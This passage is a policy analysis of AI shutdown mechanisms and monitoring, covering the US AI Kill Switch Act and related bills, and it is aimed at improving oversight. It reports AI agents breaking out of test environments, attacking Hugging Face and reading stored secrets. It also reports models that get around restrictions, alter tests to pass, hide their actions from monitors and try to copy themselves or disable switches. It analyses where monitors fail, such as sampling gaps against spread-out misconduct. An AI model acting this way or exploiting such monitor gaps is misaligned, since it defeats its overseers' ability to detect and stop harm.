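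An exchange-wide halt would stop trading if prices fell far enough, whether people or AI systems were selling. A kill switch for faulty AI models would let other traders continue, but someone would first have to work out which models were faulty. RTS 6 already requires firms to know which algorithm sent each order. This would help identify the sellers, but it wouldn't show that they were wrong to sell. In a crash that lasts minutes, a halt based on price is therefore the more practical automatic safeguard, and regulators can use the pause to decide which models should stay switched off.

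Securities regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider its influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. ESMA also advises firms to consider new tests after they retrain a machine-learning component or change the logic of a kill switch, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. Firms that use another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. India may go further, as its securities regulator promised in May 2026 to issue specific guidelines for AI-driven trading, according to Kalinga TV's *SEBI to Regulate AI Trading Amid Rising Cyber Threats* (2026).

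## What AI laws and bills require

Financial regulators require trading firms to have software that automatically blocks abnormal orders. None of the main AI laws and bills requires a comparable safeguard. Several require a shutdown capability but leave a person to decide when to use it, and some let a government order a stop.

| Law or bill | Status | Automatic actuation | Human shutdown capability | Government power to order a stop |
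|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024; Articles 14 and 15 apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Optional | Required for high-risk systems | Yes |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | No | Required | Through a court |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | No | No | No |
| China's generative AI measures | In effect since August 2023 | No | Only for illegal content | Yes |
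| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 | No | Required | Yes |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July 2026 | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September 2026 | None reported | Required | None reported |
| US Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |

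### Europe, California and China

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that help to run a water supply or select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring them to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

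The article sets no response time. A button could therefore satisfy its wording even on a system that causes harm within seconds, although the act's general duty to manage risks might still require something faster. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and lets providers achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, so an automatic fallback is one option among several.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Separately, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw the model.

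California came close to enacting SB 1047 in 2024. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing centres would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training such models.

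Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

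China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend a service in serious cases. Because these rules cover content, they do little to stop an agent from damaging a computer network. The country's nonbinding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) is more relevant, since it recommends that people keep final control and mentions circuit breakers for extreme situations.

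### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, 90 days after enactment to write rules. The rules would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down.

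A system is covered only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and the company offers it to outsiders. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

Both amounts leave gaps. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so on a literal reading even a very powerful model could escape the rules for months. Because the bill uses current prices, a model whose computing would cost $150 million today would no longer be covered if prices fell by 40 percent. The department could close any gaps it notices when it updates the definitions each year.

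The American bill's thresholds also cover different systems from the EU's. A small model that controls a city's water pumps would fall under Article 14 but not the American bill, while a very large coding assistant would usually fall only under the American bill. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies equally to the American bill.

#### Incidents and orders

A company would have 15 days to report a *covered incident* after learning of it. The term includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes any *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

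That last definition is very broad. A coding assistant that alters a test to pass it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If a model carried out 100 million tasks a day and did something similar in one of every million, its developer would have to send the department 100 reports a day. Officials could then miss a serious report among the trivial ones, as operators miss alarms when too many go off at once.

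The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The action could range from suspending one account to shutting the model down. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the department would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied.

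The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the department can issue an order only after an incident has happened, not on a credible warning alone. The incident need not have hurt anyone, so the department could act on a model that had hidden something from its monitor. The bill does tell the department to consider a graduated scheme that responds to credible risks, but only as part of the capabilities companies must have.

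#### Penalties

A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect. If the department did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

The higher penalty is much less severe for a large company than for a small one. A developer that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty is 15 times its daily revenue. For a developer that earns $50 billion, the penalty is about 15 percent of daily revenue, so the company could profit from disobeying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably matter more than the penalty to a company of that size.

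Another provision weakens the duty to have a working switch. A technical defect that leads to a violation is not treated as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency could apparently avoid any penalty by repairing it the following week. Because the 30 days start at discovery, a company that never tests the control can leave a defect undiscovered and uncorrected without missing the deadline. Under a similar rule, the owner of the Salem reactor could have used the same defence for its sticking breakers.

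#### Incidents during testing

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, so without an exclusion they would have to report their own experiments. But the breach that prompted the bill began inside such a test. In that breach, agents built by the AI company OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover a similar case, and notes that one of the models involved had not been released to the public.

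It is unclear whether the bill's testing exclusion still applies when an agent attacks a real company during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and such an agent has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the exclusion still applied because the test was still running. Legislators could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects any computer outside the test. They would need a separate change to cover models that companies use only internally.

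#### What the rules would have to add

Compared with the rule for the chemical vessel, the bill leaves several clauses empty.

| Clause | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred |
| Response time | The company confirms compliance "as soon as practicable" |
| Authority | Action proportionate to the incident |
| Independence | Nothing |
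| Reset | Nothing on who may restart the model or what they must check first |
| Testing | An audit after an order, but no regular test |
| Reporting | 15 days for covered incidents |
| Review | Yearly updates to the rules |

Homeland Security could supply most of these in its rules. Independence matters most, because a model may interfere with its own shutdown. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which opposes the bill, describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. That is a good reason to put the control somewhere the model cannot reach, such as the power supply or network connection, rather than to go without one.

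The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump has promised to veto Democrats' legislation. A bill with Republican support might still have a chance, because AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

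### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler mandate in the AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, and would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

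Paul's objection is stronger against an open-ended mandate than against H.R. 9917, whose thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. But prescription software built on a covered model would still stop working if the model stopped. The Senate did not vote on the merits of Kennedy's bill, so Paul's objection shows only that the bill lacked unanimous support.

The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses an earlier step, detection. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. These would cover a continuous inventory of agents, checks on their actions and logs that nobody can secretly alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to follow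 them. Axios said the bill was due to be introduced on 3 September, but on 16 September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it as not formally introduced.

An inventory does not itself stop an agent, but it complements a shutdown switch because a company cannot stop an agent it does not know about. A company with only a switch might find out too late that it needed to use it.

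The FRONTIER Act goes furthest towards prevention. WLRN reports that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it could therefore apply before anything had gone wrong and to a model still in development, but it would rely on evidence that is harder to judge. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better.

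### Days to report, minutes to act

The reporting deadlines in these texts run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident.

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | None |

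Knight Capital's faulty router lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A 15-day reporting deadline is 480 times as long, and even California's 24-hour report would have arrived long after the damage was done. Such reports can help regulators prevent the next accident, but they cannot trigger the response to a fast one.

Homeland Security can issue an order without waiting for a report, but it must first learn of the incident. Suppose an agent starts copying hospital records at noon and finishes at 3 pm. The company notices at 1 pm and calls the department at once. Officials need an hour to establish what is happening, an hour to consult Commerce and the intelligence director, and half an hour to draft and send the order. The company receives it at 3:30 pm, half an hour after the agent has finished. If the company had stopped the agent itself at 1:05 pm, it would have protected almost two-thirds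 of the records. An automatic limit on copying could have protected nearly all of them.

A government order is more useful against a danger that lasts for days. For example, a company might keep selling a model after researchers find a way around its safeguards, or it might disagree with officials about how dangerous the model is. In those cases, a few hours of consultation do little harm and may prevent a mistake.

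Every version of the switch depends on detecting the problem. Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, calls detection the real bottleneck, because nobody can shut down what they never saw. Bill Gates has similarly argued that a switch also needs continuous automated monitoring. A monitor that only alerts a person would shorten the hour it took the company to notice. Whether the monitor should also stop the agent depends on how often it would be wrong.

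### Who should hold the switch

A company can act fastest and knows its model best, which favours Kennedy's approach. But it does not bear all the harm its model can do. Suppose a model behaves suspiciously, and leaving it on for another day has a probability p of causing $1 billion in damage to outsiders. The company expects to pay a tenth of any damage. Stopping the model for a day would cost the company $10 million in revenue and its customers $30 million.

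If everyone's losses count, the company should stop the model when p × $1 billion exceeds $40 million, which is when p is more than 4 percent. If the company counts only its own losses, it will stop the model when p × $100 million exceeds $10 million, which is when p is more than 10 percent. Between 4 and 10 percent, the company would keep running a model it should stop, and this is the best argument for letting someone else order a shutdown.

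Officials have their own biases. If the public would blame them for a disaster but not for an outage, they may shut down a model over a 1 percent chance of disaster. They may also use the power for other purposes, such as to punish a company the government dislikes. The appeal to a court and the report to Congress in H.R. 9917 guard against this, though both come after the shutdown.

The US government has in effect already ordered a shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new models made by Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic said the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for bypassing one model's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended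 both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the episode showed that the government has great power but no coherent rules on when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). H.R. 9917 would supply some of those rules, but it would not limit the export controls. A government that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could therefore use those controls again.

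*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would trigger a shutdown, but its definition of loss of control leaves it very unclear when one would be justified.

On balance, a company should have the means and the duty to stop its model immediately, and the government should be able to order a stop when the company will not. Finance has a similar arrangement, in which a firm's own controls act before the exchange halts trading. The government would then rarely need to act fast, so it would be easier to require good evidence before it orders a stop.

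### Businesses that depend on the model

A shutdown also stops the work of every business that relies on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that kill switches would add a point of failure to banking, power grids and water systems as AI agents spread through them. Marlin adds that criminals might steal the switch, hold it for ransom or forge a shutdown order.

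The first objection is partly wrong about what a kill switch law would change. When a company runs a model on its own servers, customers already depend on the company being able and willing to keep the model running, and Anthropic suspended two models in June without any such law. The new risks are mistaken or forged shutdown orders and an extra control that attackers could find. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce these risks but slow the response. A company could let one employee block a single account and require two to stop the whole model.

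The harm from an outage depends on how long it lasts and what customers can use instead. A bank whose staff can answer customers for two days without the model could cope with a brief suspension, but less easily with the five days Homeland Security may take to answer a petition. The June suspension may have lasted up to 18 days. A bank that used one of Anthropic's two new models as the backup for the other would have lost both at once. To avoid this common-cause failure, a bank needs a model from another company, an older version the order does not cover, or people who can still do the work.

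Narrower action costs customers less than stopping the model. If the company in the earlier example could remove the danger by blocking one capability, at a total cost of $4 million, the block would be worthwhile if p were above 0.4 percent, a tenth of the threshold for stopping the model. Under H.R. 9917, the department must consider requiring such measures, including slowing a model down or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, and must weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, but it does not have to adopt the measures. The June order is a good reason to adopt them, because a restriction meant for some users became a shutdown for all of them when the company had no way to apply it selectively.

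TechTarget reports that some businesses already put similar provisions in their contracts with AI suppliers. A contract can let a customer stop an agent in its own systems, and it could require notice of a shutdown or access to an older version. It does not protect people who are not party to it, such as the customers of another bank that the agent attacks.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

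Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a switch on the developer's servers cannot stop copies running elsewhere. Marlin points out that criminals can also run open or foreign models beyond the reach of any US order. SB 1047 reflected this limit by applying the full shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled. Its duty on computing centres would have covered some other copies, but not those abroad or on private machines.

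The same difficulty arises if a model copies itself. H.R. 9917 treats a model's unauthorised access to its own *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a loss of control. But once a copy has left the developer's systems, an order to the developer stops only the original. An automatic block on large outgoing transfers would be much more useful, because it could act before the copy was complete.

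An agent that has broken into a network may have created accounts or installed programs that keep working after the model is stopped. Marlin therefore argues that the switch has to cut off the agent's access to other systems as well as stop the model. In practice, a company would have to cancel the agent's passwords and close its connections when it stopped the model, and the affected organisation would still have to search its network for anything the agent left behind.

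A switch still has some use despite these limits, because many businesses use AI through the developer's own service. But a mandate covering only those services would protect people much better from accidents on them than from criminals who run AI elsewhere.

### Costs and benefits

H.R. 9917 contains no estimate of its costs or benefits, and no official estimate appears to have been published. The Congressional Budget Office normally prepares a cost estimate only after a committee approves a bill. The estimate would mainly cover the federal budget and the cost to companies, and would not include the value of preventing accidents.

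The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight. Over several years, oversight would therefore cost more than building the system to the required standard. The assessment did not show how many accidents a stop button would prevent, and its figures predate today's AI agents.

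An American estimate would have to establish what the shutdown capability costs, what mistaken shutdowns cost, and how often the bill would prevent a disaster. As a rough example, suppose the bill covers eight companies and each spends $25 million a year on its shutdown capability. Suppose also that officials mistakenly stop a model once a decade for five days, at a cost of $40 million a day. The annual cost would be $220 million, with $200 million for the shutdown capability and $20 million for the mistakes. The bill would break even if it prevented one $10 billion disaster about every 45 years.

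Companies that can already shut down their models would spend much less. At $2 million per company, the total would fall to $36 million a year, more than half of it from mistaken shutdowns. Preventing one such disaster in about 280 years would cover that cost. But the benefit would also be smaller, because these companies' existing controls might already stop some of the disasters.

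## Deciding on automatic shutdown for fast AI agents

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a switch but leave people to decide when to use it. People may be too slow to stop an AI *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, for example by running programs, sending messages or changing files. An agent can act every few seconds, and a company may run thousands of them at once. But speed alone is not enough reason to make shutdown automatic, since people had days to act in the best-documented incident so far.

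### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments, without some of the usual safeguards, to measure the models' full ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that tests starting on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

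The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the timing.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Relative to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and unauthorised internet access | 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff advise that the test need not stop | 2 weeks before |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take the affected service offline; tests resume on 7 July | 5 days before |
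| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent first obtains confidential data from Hugging Face | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | 8 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | 8 days after |

The attack ended without OpenAI's help. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained it before anyone knew where it came from. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, but METR could not establish why. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

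A person who understood the early warnings would have had plenty of time to act. Even after agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, they took almost 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of those machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of them. Some of the warnings came from other test and training runs, so stopping those runs might not have prevented the attack. But OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July before the people leading its response understood that agents were communicating with one another. The owner of the Salem reactor made a similar mistake when it restarted the plant without knowing that the automatic shutdown had failed.

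The incident is therefore a better argument for reliable detection and a duty to stop than for a device faster than any person. Still, the people involved responded poorly to the alerts. On 27 June they decided not to stop, and on 19 July they took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping. In that time, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen access to read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. A device that paused the tests at 12:03 would have prevented this, and so would a person who had to decide within half an hour.

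METR based its numbers on data that OpenAI supplied. Three researchers spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report, including its timeline.

### One alarm, two possible responses

Other hazards may leave much less time. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents working on its customers' accounts, and each takes an action every 5 seconds. Together they take 24,000 actions in the two minutes a person spends reviewing an alarm about one agent. That agent takes only 24 of them, so pausing it gives the reviewer time without interrupting the rest.

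The 1,000 agents take 17.28 million actions a day, so a monitor that raises one false alarm per million actions would raise about 17 a day. Suppose pausing one agent costs $10 in delayed work, halting all of them costs $100,000, and a real problem would cause $1 million of damage if nobody stopped it.

| | Pause one agent | Halt all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each false alarm | $10 | $100,000 |
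| Cost of false alarms per day | $173 | $1.73 million |
| Worthwhile if the chance of a real problem is above | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The last row follows from the expected-loss criterion, which divides the harm a response causes by the damage it prevents. If a real problem arises once every 100 days and the monitor catches 80 percent of these problems in time, about one alarm in 2,200 is real. That rate easily justifies pausing an agent but falls far short of justifying a halt to all of them.

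More serious damage lowers both thresholds. If the damage would be $1 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it could justify a general halt at every alarm, but only if the halt would prevent damage that pausing the suspect agent alone would not. Stopping the other 999 agents is useful when several agents are causing the problem together, as they were in July.

A better rule is therefore to halt all the agents only when several trigger alarms close together, say five within ten minutes. If false alarms were independent, they would cause a general halt about once in 20 years. They won't be fully independent, because a software update could make many agents behave unusually at once. If one false alarm in 1,000 has such a shared cause, the company will have a needless general halt about every two months. Averaged over time, this would cost $1,700 a day, a thousandth of the cost of halting at every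 alarm. In July more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours, so a count across agents could have given a strong signal if the monitor had recognised the behaviour.

The false-alarm rate also determines whether people can review the alarms. At two minutes each, 17 alarms a day take about 35 minutes to review. At one false alarm per 10,000 actions, the company would need 58 hours of review a day, so at least three people would have to be on duty at all times. They would probably start dismissing alarms without looking at them.

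Running the monitor may cost more than the needless pauses it causes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. If the 1,000 agents use $20,000 of computing a day, the monitor costs $4,000 a day, more than 20 times the cost of needless pauses. The protection would still be worthwhile in this example because it prevents an average of $8,000 of damage a day.

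### From blocking an action to halting everything

A company can respond to an alarm in several ways short of stopping every agent. Each leaves something unfinished, and the more disruptive the response, the more carefully the company should decide whether to restart.

| Response | What it leaves unfinished | Who should be able to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The agent keeps working and may try another way | Nobody has to, but staff should review repeated blocks |
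| Pause one agent | Half-completed work and any programs the agent started | The user after a minor alarm, a second person after a serious one |
| Withdraw credentials or network access | Programs that need neither keep running | Security staff, who issue new credentials |
| Switch to a more limited model | Work the limited model cannot do | The manager of the service, once staff know the cause |
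| Halt all agents | All current work, and repairs to whatever the agents changed | A senior manager with no stake in the deadline |

Blocking works well for a self-contained action, such as a payment above a limit, but less well against a persistent agent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped. A device could therefore pause any agent after blocking three of its actions.

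Pausing an agent can itself cause harm. If the agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, pausing it leaves a customer without that money. The designer can let the agent finish the transfer first or have a separate program reverse it.

Withdrawing *credentials*, the passwords and keys that give an agent access to other systems, also affects programs that the agent has left running. A company can cut off one agent this way only if that agent has its own credentials; otherwise it has to cut off every agent that shares them. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one set of credentials for the service that agents misused, and OpenAI removed that set from new runs in early July.

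The more limited model is a fallback, like the simple controller in the Simplex architecture. It might answer customers' questions but leave changes to their accounts for later. But a different model is not necessarily safe. An unreleased research model drove most of the July attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had drawn some of them away from their tasks. The fallback should therefore have fewer permissions than the agent it replaces and not receive that agent's notes.

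People may still need to clean up after a full shutdown. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. A company can also miss something it meant to stop. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. A switch for "all agents" needs a complete inventory of them, which the Stop Rogue AI Act would encourage.

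These responses need not happen in order when time is short. If an agent can delete a database in ten seconds, a device that waits for three blocked actions, spaced five seconds apart, may act too late.

### What developers say they operate

OpenAI has published the most detail, so most of the available evidence comes from one company describing its own systems.

The long-horizon post of July 2026 describes a monitor for agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI built it after the persistent model got around restrictions during internal use. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result is not. It can pause a session automatically and alert the user, who may then let the agent continue. Because the response is automatic but mild, it fits the calculation for the 1,000 agents well. The restart is the weak point, because the user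 usually wants the work finished, as did the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings.

In training and testing, a person decides whether to stop. In its August statement, OpenAI set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something concerning. If a critical security boundary appears to have been violated, staff receive an urgent page. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof therefore favours stopping, as it favoured automation in the 1981 proposal for reactors. Staff no longer need to be sure that something is wrong before they pause the activity, whereas the staff on 27 June apparently felt they did.

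The two periods add up to an hour, which would have been soon enough on 19 July, but the 1,000 account agents would take 720,000 actions in that time. OpenAI's technical report mentions a further safeguard under development that would automatically end a test if the people paged did not respond within a short time. In 1980, NRC staff considered a similar delay for reactors.

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, detectors that need little computing power first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines anything that still looks suspicious. The later stages use more computing power but have less to examine. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research, reports that Anthropic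 and Google DeepMind also run low-compute detectors in front of larger models. That research was about people trying to trick a model into giving harmful answers, which is a different problem from an agent exceeding its task.

OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5 percent of the activity that the first detectors clear, since they may miss something. If an agent's misconduct is spread over 14 separately sampled pieces of activity, the chance that at least one reaches the second stage is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent. It takes 45 pieces to reach 90 percent. Random checks therefore help against long campaigns but do very little against a single harmful action. Activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its employees' coding agents goes straight to the second stage, where the company is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acts every 5 seconds takes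 360 actions in that time.

Accounts differ on whether this system can stop work by itself. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that in critical cases it can automatically halt the affected work until someone investigates. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes alerts to people, who then investigate and act. The first claim comes secondhand from a single news site, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI has automated this decision.

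OpenAI now also tries to prevent agents from needing to be stopped. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, commits the company to training its most advanced models without live internet access and to a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, the kind of documented argument that the new rules for driverless cars rely on. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace safety cases to older safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). How strict a safety case is depends on who judges it, and at OpenAI the judges are the company's own staff. An internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review their decisions, but no outside regulator has to accept the argument before the company goes ahead.

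### How well the monitors work

In the most encouraging result, OpenAI ran recorded activity from the July incident past its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. The alert came more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

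The half-hour figure depends on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained Hugging Face's data. If "more than 30 hours" means only slightly more, the alert would have come almost two days after that first connection, but it would still have left ample time to stop the attack.

A replay is an easy test, because the engineers already knew what the monitors had to find. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check. Coverage may matter as much as accuracy, since the July tests ran without these monitors and even a perfect one would not have helped.

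The monitors also caught a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The company then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. This response was much faster than the eight days in July, but the 1,000 account agents would take 216,000 actions in 18 minutes.

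Two successes out of two are little evidence of the monitor's failure rate. In a fair sample of two incidents, a monitor that misses 77 percent of incidents would catch both about 5 percent of the time. These two are not a fair sample, because incidents the monitor missed may never become known. The replay tests of the monitor for long-running agents are weak evidence too. OpenAI says this monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions than before and that those it missed were low in severity, but the company used a small set of cases, gave no percentages and judged the severity itself.

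Outside evidence is more mixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found several flaws in the monitoring system as it stood in July, and had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises research in which automated auditors looked for models trained to sabotage their work. The auditors caught the models whose sabotage was obvious, but people had to read the transcripts to find the subtler ones.

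The choice between pausing one agent and halting all of them depends on the false-alarm rate. OpenAI's August statement and technical report do not give one, so the figure of one per million actions is an assumption. OpenAI has acknowledged that the first version of its monitor for long-running agents was deliberately conservative and that it has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt less often. A regulator who wanted to require automatic halts would first need companies to count their alarms and report how many were false.

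### Where the comparison with older devices breaks down

AI developers don't have the kind of failure records that reactor designers could consult for control rods, or the agreement that existed about what a reactor's sensors were measuring.

No instrument measures whether an agent has exceeded its task the way a gauge measures pressure. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to take a shortcut, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Two reviewers could therefore read the same transcript and disagree about whether an alarm was false. Until developers agree on definitions, comparisons of false-alarm rates between companies will mean little.

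The failure rates are unknown and may stay that way for some time. Even to show that a monitor misses fewer than one incident in ten, a company would need 29 detections in a row, as with trials of control-room crews. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a monitor's record with one model may not apply to the next. The NRC had a similar difficulty with rare reactor failures, but it could combine decades of operating data from much the same equipment.

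An AI agent may be able to affect the controls that protect others from it, unlike a pressure vessel, which cannot interfere with its own relief valve.

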